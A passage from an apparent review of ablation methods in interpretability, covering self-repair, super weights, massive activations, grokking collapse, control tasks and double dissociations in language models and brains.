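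Ye and Cui reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in the residual stream of Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. The reserved ("fenced") dimensions served as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. In the first stage of training, they inserted the correct flags at every layer. They then stopped inserting them and trained the model to produce the flags itself. The model could still keep its own representations in the other 3,056 dimensions.

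Afterwards, changing the flags changed what the model wrote. When asked for a funny story with the animal and dog flags on, it wrote about a dog. With the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. Probes on layer 10 measured how much information remained outside the flags.

| Topic | Original model, all dimensions | Trained model, flags excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
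| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 percentage points on the five flagged topics, but by only 1.6 on finance. Ye and Cui conclude that the model had begun to erode its other representations because keeping two copies is inefficient.

The results support a partial loss of those copies, but they don't show whether the model could still use what remained. Without the flags, a probe could still identify programming 93.2% of the time. The experiments that changed the flags don't rule out a backup either, because turning a flag off falsely signals to the model that the topic is absent. A test for a backup would have to make the flags uninformative and then measure whether the model still handled the topics correctly.

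Rushing and Nanda's work suggests how backups could exist despite pressure for efficiency. They observed that the backup name movers in the indirect object task sometimes copy names on ordinary text. When they gave these heads the input that the main name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names too. A head that is mostly inactive on one task can therefore be useful on others, so the network doesn't have to reserve parameters for a spare.

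### Necessary to the route or to the capability

Rushing and Nanda consider a network that fully compensates for losing a component with a large direct effect, and ask whether the component was irrelevant or was important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility for an answer belongs to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the parts that would have replaced that layer. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which concern what caused a particular event, may help.

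Part of the disagreement is about which counterfactual to test. The test for necessity to the capability, as defined earlier, sets S to s₀ and lets the other components change in response. The test for necessity to the route in use also freezes all the other components, M, at m(x), their activity in the intact network on input x. S is necessary to that route if accuracy falls to chance under do(S = s₀, M = m(x)).

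If everything else were frozen, including the normalisation scale, removing the name mover heads' direct contribution would leave a margin of about 0.05, or 2% of the original. When the rest of the model can respond to the removal, the margin is 2.29, or 89% of the original. The heads were essential to the route GPT-2 small was using, but they are not necessary for the capability.

The frozen test can be criticized for creating a network that could never occur naturally, with suppressing heads still lowering the score of an answer that the name movers no longer promote. The live test also departs from normal operation, because it includes contributions that the intact network didn't make on those sentences. A researcher explaining why the network output "Mary" needs the frozen test, since the explanation depends on which heads supplied the name in the intact run. For an engineer trying to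 remove the capability, the live test is the relevant one, because it shows that zeroing the three heads would leave most of the capability in place.

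## When a capability collapses although its mechanism was not removed

An ablation can destroy a capability but leave the parts that compute the answer in place. The ablated component then looks more important than it was, which is the opposite of the error that self-repair can cause. This can happen in at least four ways. The ablation may remove a condition that the whole network needs to run, or cut a route that every answer shares. It may send later layers activity that they can't handle. Or it may remove a second component along with the intended one, when the capability depended on the second.

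### Constants that the whole network needs

Setting a single weight to zero is enough to ruin Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran seven standard tests on the damaged model. The table shows four of them, with the fraction of the original score that the model retained on each, calculated from the published scores.

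| Test | Chance | Intact | Super weight zeroed | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0% | 73.5% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 75.3% | 39.6% | 0.29 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 78.7% | 59.9% | 0.35 |
| WinoGrande (which of two things a sentence refers to) | 50% | 70.0% | 56.1% | 0.31 |

Zeroing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered the average over all seven tests by less than one point. Without the super weight, the model cannot produce sensible text on any subject. A researcher who had run only ARC-Easy could truthfully report that the super weight is necessary for answering school science questions, but that result would not show where the model stores or uses scientific knowledge.

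The super weight is in the last matrix of an early MLP block, where it multiplies the output of a very active neuron. The product is a huge number in one dimension of the residual stream, and it persists through the later layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described such numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations that a short sentence produces at one depth. The largest was about 2,000, while the median activation was about 0.2. The huge activations occurred on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

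Sun and colleagues set these four activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the activations to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive activations to be present, but they can be constant, like G in the gate circuit.

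Massive activations seem to matter because they affect attention. In the layers after they appear, attention heads concentrate on the tokens that hold them. What the heads collect from those tokens is almost the same at every position, so it acts as a constant added to their output. An ablation in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) supports this account. Removing what the first MLP block of LLaMA3 8B writes to the opening token eliminated the concentration of attention in every later layer. So massive activations are part of how these models regulate attention but, like G, are not part of the mechanism for any particular answer.

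Not every model depends this much on its massive activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
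|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that would tell a researcher in advance which models will collapse.

In a similar follow-up on super weights, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*) confirmed the collapse in five models using the published locations. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. That conclusion is too strong, because Yu and colleagues located super weights by spikes in activity, not by size, and even in Llama-7B some weights larger than the super weight were dispensable. The null results show that size is a poor guide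 to finding super weights, but the five models may still have them elsewhere.

The replication also shows how much the measured damage can depend on the metric. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, so it could hardly predict text. Yet its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, a retained fraction of 0.73. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a model can still rank four fixed answers after losing most of its ability to generate text.

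It is less clear what else the super weight does. When Yu and colleagues zeroed it but restored the massive activation it normally creates, the average score rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the loss. That may be an overestimate, because two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to the hundredth of a point, which is odd when perplexity on Wikipedia text was still 127 times too high. On the other five tests, the recovery was 31%.

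Yu and colleagues also observed that without the super weight, Llama-7B becomes about twice as likely to output "the", five times as likely to output a full stop and ten times as likely to output a comma. They conclude that super weights suppress such words. The psychologist Richard Gregory warned against this kind of inference in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961). Removing a resistor from a radio may make the remaining circuit howl, but it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to prevent howling. Similarly, a language model that can no longer use its context may fall back on the most common tokens whichever part is missing. The rise in "the" would therefore be evidence about the super weight only if equally severe damage elsewhere had a different effect.

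### Routes that every answer shares

Freezing an enabling constant at its usual value does no harm. Freezing a bottleneck does, because it carries content. Suppose a network has separate circuits for two tasks, which compute z₁ and z₂, and a shared output step R that turns either result into a word:

out₁ = R(z₁) and out₂ = R(z₂)

Ablating R destroys both capabilities, although z₁ and z₂ are still correct. R is a step in both computations, but losing it does not show how the network computes z₁. Seghier and Price (2023) make the same point about strokes in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*. Many tasks rely on the same sensory, motor and attentional functions, so damage to one of these functions can impair several tasks at once.

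*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a capability collapsing during training. It studies small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113, a task with 113 possible answers, so chance accuracy is 0.9%. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and learn to answer new ones only much later, which is known as grokking. Some of these networks then lost the capability as training continued, sometimes in a single training step.

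One step changes both the representation that enters the final layer and the readout, the matrix that turns that representation into a score for each answer. For five such failures, the researchers paired each representation with each readout and measured accuracy on held-out sums.

| Network | Old representation, old readout | New representation, old readout | Old representation, new readout | New representation, new readout |
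|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 98.7% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

The old readout worked as well on the new representation as on the old one, while the new readout failed on both. Network 2 performed at chance even though the vector entering its readout was good enough for the old readout to score perfectly.

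The arithmetic of the failure is simple. Let h be the vector that enters the readout, μ its average over the training examples, and ΔW the change that the step made to the readout. The scores then change by

ΔW·h = ΔW(h − μ) + ΔW·μ

The last term is the same for every input, so it favours the same answers for every question. The average vector had grown to a length of more than 10,000, so a small change in the weights made this term a large offset. Adding only this offset to the old readout's scores reproduced the accuracy of the failed networks to within 0.33 percentage points. Adding only the other term left accuracy between 87.2% and 100%.

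Janati and colleagues also trained new linear readouts on failed networks, using only the original training examples. These readouts scored between 98.2% and 100% on held-out sums. Readouts trained the same way on the networks while they were still memorising scored at most 1.12%, so the new readouts were not learning to add by themselves. The information needed for addition had therefore survived the collapse.

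The five runs prove that a score can fall to chance while the representation remains usable, though they are not a collapse test because nothing was ablated. This outcome may not be typical, since the runs were selected for study and a different architecture behaved differently. In four other networks, which included a normalisation step, the collapse came from changes to the token vectors at the input. New readouts trained after those failures scored between 2.65% and 93.82%, so much of the usable information was sometimes lost too.

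### What patching between two versions of a network shows

In a related experiment, Janati and colleagues trained two copies of a four-layer network further from the same saved state. They froze the token vectors and the readout in the first copy and let everything change in the second, which eventually scored only 45.85%. They then copied activity from the first copy's last MLP block into the second copy and read the result with each copy's readout.

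| Activity copied from the first copy | Accuracy with the first copy's readout | Accuracy with the second copy's readout |
|---|---|---|
| The block's whole output | 97.61% | 4.46% |
| Only its "addition" component | 99.99% | 5.05% |

The copied activity gives nearly perfect answers when paired with the readout it developed alongside, but lowers accuracy from 45.85% to about 5% when paired with the receiving network's readout. This is because the two copies of the network had come to encode the answer in incompatible ways. A researcher who had run only the usual patching experiment, which leaves the receiving network's readout in place, might have concluded that the copied activity contained no useful information.

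These figures don't show that the second copy's own representation was intact, because the activity came from the first. Nor does the 99.99% show that the network adds by a particular algorithm. The researchers obtained the addition component by averaging over all the pairs of numbers that have the same sum:

P(a, b) = (1/113) · Σₜ h(a + t, b − t)

where t runs from 0 to 112 and the sums are modulo 113. This average puts information about the right answer into the result. Janati and colleagues show that even a lookup table, correct on its training examples and blank elsewhere, becomes perfect after the same averaging, provided that each answer occurs at least once in training. The 97.61% for the whole output is better evidence, because that test involves no averaging.

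### Later parts thrown off by unfamiliar activity

An ablation can also disrupt a later part that does not get its content from the ablated component. This happens because the later part has adapted to a certain level or pattern of input and malfunctions when the input changes suddenly.

In the best-known demonstration, from neuroscience, Otchy and colleagues (2015) compared temporary inactivation of brain areas with permanent lesions of the same areas (*Acute Off-Target Effects of Neural Circuit Manipulations*). Temporarily inactivating the motor cortex of rats severely degraded movements they had learned for a task, and temporarily inactivating an area called Nif in songbirds did the same to their learned song. After permanent lesions, however, both skills recovered without retraining. Otchy and colleagues traced the difference in the songbirds to HVC, an area that receives input from Nif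 and helps control song. Silencing Nif disturbed activity in HVC, but after a lesion this disturbance faded within days, as the song recovered.

Biologists distinguish instructive inputs from permissive ones. The pattern of an instructive input determines what the receiving part does, while a permissive input only has to be present for that part to work. According to Otchy and colleagues, Nif's role in a song the bird already knows is largely permissive, because HVC can support the song without Nif once its own activity has returned to normal.

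A serious objection to this reading is that a brain changes in the days after a lesion, so the recovered skill may rely on circuits that the healthy animal didn't use for it. If so, the sudden inactivation correctly showed what the intact brain relied on, and recovery then hid it. Seghier and Price raise a version of this problem when they ask whether a region still counts as necessary if symptoms last only until the surviving circuits adapt. The disturbance in HVC shows that silencing Nif had effects beyond Nif, but losing any input that HVC really used would also disturb it. Timing alone can't settle which reading is right. A more direct test would keep Nif's overall activity normal but change its pattern. If the song then changed in a corresponding way, the input would be instructive.

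A trained network whose weights stay fixed can't recover over days as the songbirds did, so if it fails without a component, it needs that component under the definition of necessity used here, however indirect the reason. But the collapse doesn't show whether the component supplied content or only kept later layers within their working range. Retraining the network doesn't settle this either, because it may learn the task again. A closer analogue of the songbirds' recovery would be to readjust only the average level and scale of the input to later layers, without using any right answers, and see whether the capability returns.

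Janati and colleagues report a possible case in a four-layer network with 99.30% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.94% when they zeroed the output of the second layer's attention block, and to 0.44% when they zeroed the third's. It stayed at 99.29% or above when they scrambled the addition component of the same outputs but kept its overall strength. One would expect this if later layers needed activity of a familiar size but not that particular content. However, the comparison is suggestive at most, because zeroing removes everything the block writes, while scrambling changed only one component of it. Zeroing may also have removed the numbers themselves, since the network can bring the two numbers together only through attention.

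Sometimes a second injury shows that the mechanism survived the first. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, describe the Sprague effect. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and a further lesion to the superior colliculus on the other side can partly restore it. The second lesion can't replace what the first destroyed, so circuits capable of the recovered vision must have survived the first, suppressed by the imbalance it caused. Similarly, in the Space Invaders network, removing neuron 0 prevents the harm caused by cutting its connection to itself.

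### Components that overlap

Strokes follow the brain's blood vessels, so they often damage neighbouring regions together. Seghier and Price divide such a lesion into a critical part, which causes the symptom, and an incidental part, which happens to be damaged with it. A researcher who sees only the whole lesion can't separate the two, and damage to the incidental region will correlate with the symptom across patients because it so often accompanies damage to the critical one.

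They set out the logic formally. Let L mean that a region is damaged and S that the patient has the symptom.

| Claim | Formula | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the region is sufficient for the symptom | L → S | not S → not L |
| Damage to the region is necessary for the symptom | S → L | not L → not S |

If a capability needs a component, then damage to that component is sufficient for the loss, which is the claim in the first row. It doesn't follow that the damage is necessary for the loss. When a capability needs both X and Y, losing either one destroys it, so a patient or network without the capability may have an undamaged X. The overlap problem is a different mistake. A researcher finds that damage to A and B together causes the loss and concludes that damage to A causes it, when B alone may be responsible.

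Separating the effects of damage to two brain regions takes many stroke patients whose lesions differ, but a researcher can ablate either of two parts of a network on its own. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used such ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* to study how language models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers had proposed that this ability comes from one of two kinds of attention head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. A function-vector head outputs a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite of the word", and adding that summary to a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

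Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads of 12 language models as induction heads and as function-vector heads, and found that some ranked high on both. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads. They then ablated induction heads while sparing those that also scored high as function-vector heads, and did the reverse for function-vector heads. With the overlap excluded, performance on tasks learned from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Earlier ablations had thus made induction heads look more important for this ability than they were.

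This method may spare the strongest induction heads, in which case the remaining ones would be a poor test of what induction contributes. The reverse ablation helps because it tests whether function-vector heads still matter when the strongest induction heads are intact. Neither comparison can separate the two contributions of a head that does both jobs. Such heads may be common at some stages of training, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change their role later. Ablating the same heads could therefore remove one mechanism early in training and a different one at the end.

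## Control tasks: telling specific damage from generic damage

Almost any ablation harms a network somewhat, so the loss of a capability shows little without a comparison. Damage is specific if only the target capability is lost, and generic if any comparable disturbance would cause the same loss. Two kinds of comparison help distinguish them, and each tests something different.

A matched random control repeats the intervention on randomly chosen components of equal number, type or size, and measures the same capability. It shows whether ablating the original component does more damage than ablating comparable ones. A control task tests whether the damage is specific to the target capability. The researcher ablates the original component and measures performance on a second task, which should stay intact if the damage is specific.

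### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that ablating component S has destroyed a capability. The two controls can then combine in four ways.

| Effect of random ablations on the target capability | Effect of ablating S on the control task | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Little or none | The damage is specific: the target needs S more than it needs other components, and the control task doesn't need S |
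| Little or none | Collapse | S is unusually important, but not to this capability in particular |
| Collapse | Little or none | The target task is fragile, and S may be no more important to it than any other component |
| Collapse | Collapse | The damage is generic, and the test shows nothing about S or the target |

The super weight in Llama-7B, for example, matters far more than other large weights do, but not to any one task in particular.

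A control task alone can't distinguish a specific loss from a fragile target, because the control task survives in both cases. A random control tests for fragility but can't rule out that the target lost something every task shares, so researchers need both. Even passing both doesn't prove that S is the mechanism, as the gate circuit showed.

In interpretability research, "control task" can also mean a test of probes, as in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, the same one every time the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels have nothing to do with what the network learned, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. On parts of speech, linear probes were more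 selective than multi-layer ones of similar accuracy. The method helps researchers interpret a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't involve damaging the network.

### What makes a control task comparable

A good control task resembles the target task in inputs, output format, difficulty and score before the intervention, but doesn't require the target capability. For a network that reports the parity of a string, a reasonable control would pair the same strings with another yes-or-no question, such as whether ones outnumber zeros. The control should also be as sensitive to noise as the target task, which is harder to arrange.

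The example below shows how an easy control task can make generic damage look specific. In each task, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the network answers correctly if a fixed margin in favour of the right answer exceeds normally distributed noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the intact network, and ablating any component raises it to 4. Accuracy is Φ(margin / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

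| Task | Margin | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after ablating any component | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 0.40 |
| Easy control | 8 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 0.95 |
| Matched control | 2 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 0.40 |

A researcher using the easy control would report that S matters for the target and hardly at all for anything else. But every component in this network gives the same result. The clean scores of the target and the easy control differ by only 2.3 points, so similar clean scores don't guarantee similar sensitivity.

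Undirected damage can cause selective losses because networks learn some items better than others. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria trained small networks on a mixture of regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular ones. The networks learned regular and frequent items first, and by the end of training their outputs for these items cleared the threshold for a correct response by the widest margin. When he removed random connections, these items were generally the last to fail. Removing random hidden units or shrinking all the weights gave similar results.

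Tasks that take several steps are also more fragile than tasks that take one. If a network gets each step of an eight-step problem right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 92% of the time. If damage lowers per-step accuracy to 90%, accuracy on a one-step control falls by 9 points, but accuracy on the eight-step problem falls by 49 points, to 43%.

A control task that is too fragile can cause the opposite error, because small side effects of an ablation can disrupt it and make specific damage look generic. Researchers can check the tasks' sensitivity in advance by ablating increasing numbers of random components and seeing whether performance on the target and control tasks declines together.

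Output format matters too. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that support hazardous knowledge, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two small Llama models, ablating one head reduced the WMDP score almost to the chance level of 25%, while average performance on three general benchmarks held up. The same ablation also reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, almost to chance. Without MMLU as a control, the head would have seemed specific to hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads support knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format. An engineer who ablated one to make a model safer might have removed its ability to answer in that format and left the hazardous knowledge in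 place.

### Comparing heads in GPT-2

If no well-matched control task exists, a researcher can combine an imperfect one with random ablations. She calculates how much more an ablation harms the target task than the control task, then does the same for random components. In the example with the easy control, ablating S gives a difference of 0.55 between the two retained fractions, but ablating any other component gives the same difference, so the effect is not specific to S.

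*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses this combined comparison on GPT-2 small. In the target task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. The control task is adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

Huang first found that an existing program for ablating heads did not ablate them. If z_h is the output of head h, and W_h is the part of the output matrix that applies to it, the attention block returns

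W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

To ablate one head, a researcher has to set its z to zero before this sum. The program's hook, the tool that makes this change, was in the wrong place, so it zeroed a slice of the finished sum, which contains a little of every head's contribution. The resulting effects for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two methods had no heads in common among their five most important. A matched random control wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the control would repeat it. Huang's code includes automatic checks that the correct hook zeroes only the intended head.

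Accuracy was a poor measure for both tasks. The network scored 0.0% on addition, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on copying, where an ablation could make the network much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats, which can show damage in both cases.

Because the measurements are noisy, the five of 144 heads with the largest measured effects are likely to rank that high partly by luck. Huang therefore chose the heads on half of the 200 copying examples and measured their effect on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random draws of five heads, and another 1,000 draws that took as many heads from each layer as the chosen set did. The table gives the average damage for this experiment and for a repeat on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model.

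| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying from the selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying from random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Damage to copying from heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Damage to copying minus damage to addition, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Damage to copying minus damage to addition, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the difference between tasks | 0.078 | 0.001 |

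In both models, no random draw of heads did as much damage to copying as the selected heads, which gives the lowest p-value possible with 1,000 draws, 0.001. A loss of 0.412 nats lowers the probability of the right word by about 34%.

It is much less clear in GPT-2 whether the damage was specific to copying. Targeting the selected heads also damaged addition by 0.273 nats (calculated by subtraction), about two thirds of the damage to copying. In nearly 8% of random draws, damage to copying exceeded damage to addition by at least as much as it did with the selected heads. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the result, the difference between tasks shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the evidence supports a replicable effect on copying in GPT-2 but not a specific one. Four of the five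 heads are in the first two layers, where damage could plausibly affect many tasks.

Addition was a weak control, however, because GPT-2 couldn't do it in the first place, so lowering the right answer's already tiny probability didn't destroy a capability. Log-probability is also more sensitive to disturbance on addition than on copying, which could hide damage that mainly affects copying. If a disturbance lowers the right answer's logit by a small amount δ and leaves the others alone, the answer's log-probability falls by about (1 − p)δ, where p is its original probability. The average log-probabilities correspond to p of about 0.44 for copying and 0.0006 for addition, so the same disturbance lowers the log-probability nearly twice as much on addition.

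The random draws also came from all 144 heads, so about one in six would include at least one selected head, which makes a difference between selected and random heads slightly harder to detect. But the random heads did little damage, so they don't show how two tasks of such different difficulty would respond to severe generic damage. A better control would use random heads that cause as much damage as the selected ones. The experiment doesn't settle whether the damage in GPT-2 is specific, and testing a second task that the model can do would be more useful than testing more addition problems.

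### Circuits that pass one control and fail the other

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani made both kinds of comparison on a larger scale. They studied five language models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. They estimated how much each component mattered for each of 1,000 examples of a task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

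Their measure of necessity compares this ablation with a random one:

necessity = (accuracy with random components ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / intact accuracy

The random components come from outside the circuit and match it in number and type. If an intact model scores 90%, and ablating the circuit lowers the score to 20% while ablating random components lowers it to 70%, the necessity is (70 − 20)/90, or 0.56. Like the score Barez and colleagues propose, this formula doesn't subtract chance performance.

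The other measure, called the specificity gap, compares circuits found for different tasks:

specificity gap for task A = loss on A from ablating A's circuit − average loss on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Both terms are losses on the same task, so the gap avoids having to match tasks for difficulty. The gap resembles a random control, except that the comparison components matter to some other task. Li and Subramani calculated it for circuits of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for circuits of single neurons, estimating importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

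| Units in the circuit | Estimate of importance | Share of one example's top units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of whole components did more harm than ablating matched random components. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm. A researcher who ran only the random control on addition could correctly report that the addition circuit is necessary, but would miss that ablating a circuit for science questions also harms addition more than ablating random components does.

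This is because the circuits are largely the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text, as heads do in models with massive activations. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56, where 1 means identical) than the circuits EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task (0.23).

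A gap near zero could also be a floor effect. If ablating any circuit reduces accuracy to zero, every loss is the same, even if the circuits contain different components. Li and Subramani also ablated smaller sets, which makes this explanation less likely. They found that ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks about as much as that task. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

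Random controls matched by type are hard to construct when a circuit uses most of the components of one type. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks among its 234 components. A circuit of about 20 components, 18 of them MLP blocks, would leave only eight MLP blocks to serve as controls. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it uses no random components.

Circuits of neurons had large specificity gaps, but fewer than one in 20 of the neurons that mattered for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, so the circuit does little to explain how the model handles any one example. There were exceptions here too. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy unchanged, and the circuit for Boolean logic had low necessity. The large gaps may also be partly due to the prompts. Neurons that matter in most examples of a task could be responding to wording that those examples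 share, which would make them specific to the prompt format rather than the capability. Testing the same capability with different wording would help separate the two.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long had to infer how a system works from selective damage. If a patient does much better on one task than on another, they call it a single dissociation. If a second patient shows the reverse pattern, the two form a double dissociation. Bullinaria describes a patient with brain damage who could read every regular word and every invented word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words. Another patient could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones.

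A single dissociation may only mean that one task is easier, as with the easy control. A double dissociation is better evidence of specific damage because, if one task were easier, generic damage would always spare that task. Many researchers have gone further and taken them as evidence that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks.

Different amounts of generic damage can also produce opposite patterns, for example when two tasks rely on the same resource but decline at different rates as it shrinks.

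| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 70% | 90% |
| Severe damage | 40% | 20% |

The mildly damaged system does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the severely damaged system does the opposite, although both have lost some of the same resource. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. A researcher can detect it by comparing the two systems on each task, which here shows that the mildly damaged system does better on both. The evidence that the tasks depend on separate resources would be stronger if each system did better than the other on one task. Even that isn't conclusive, since Bullinaria notes that damage throughout a single network can produce the same pattern when one group of items is more regular and the other more frequent.

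Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in an artificial network that had no separate module for either. The network learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings, and it represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract words. One set of connections led from the spelling towards the meaning, and another linked the meaning to "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle on the right meaning.

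Removing connections from the spelling mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. Bullinaria explains that abstract words, which have few features, depended more on the direct connections, while concrete words made more use of the clean-up units. A researcher who saw only the two patterns of damage might wrongly infer that the network had separate modules for concrete and abstract words, when in fact both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

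Whether this refutes the inference to modules depends partly on how "module" is defined. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but points out that the two damaged sites do contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and suggests avoiding the term "module" altogether. That is sensible for collapse tests, because a double dissociation shows that two ablations have different effects, which can be true even if neither component is dedicated to one task.

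Chance can also produce double dissociations. Plaut found enough variation among lesions of equal size to raise doubts about conclusions from single patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route in which apparent double dissociations were just the two tails of a bell curve. A researcher who tries many ablations and reports the two most opposite results could find a double dissociation in almost any network. Bullinaria adds that in small networks a single unit can have a large effect on the output, so damage produces wild fluctuations that look like dissociations but disappear in larger networks. Choosing the components on one set of data and testing them on another, as in Huang's experiment, protects against these chance results.

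### Studies that report selective loss

The circuits that Li and Subramani extracted suggest that large parts of a model serve every task. Bair and colleagues nevertheless found small groups of attention heads whose loss was highly selective. They ablated random subsets of heads, measured performance each time, and used a regression that favours sparse solutions to estimate each head's effect:

y = Φx + ε

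Each row of Φ records which heads the researchers ablated in one trial, y contains the resulting scores, x contains the heads' unknown effects, and ε is noise. The method can work with 100 or 200 trials instead of thousands because it assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Self-repair violates the second assumption, so the method could miss heads with good backups. The table shows how many percentage points six Llama and Qwen models lost when they zeroed the top five heads for each capability.

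| Capability | Loss on the target task | Average loss on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing code | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

A damaged model might still pass the general benchmarks because they only require choosing between given answers, while a mathematical word problem requires a chain of correct steps. For mathematics, another result largely answers this worry. Bair and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on simple sums in multiple-choice form. Ablating the heads found with word problems lowered the score on these sums by 60.2 points, but lowered the general benchmarks by only 1.0 point. Since both tests were multiple choice, their format can't explain why the mathematics score fell so much more. Two of the five heads also appear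 in an earlier study of arithmetic, where one attended mainly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The evidence for code, swearing and rhyming is weaker, because those tasks require the model to write text and the controls don't.

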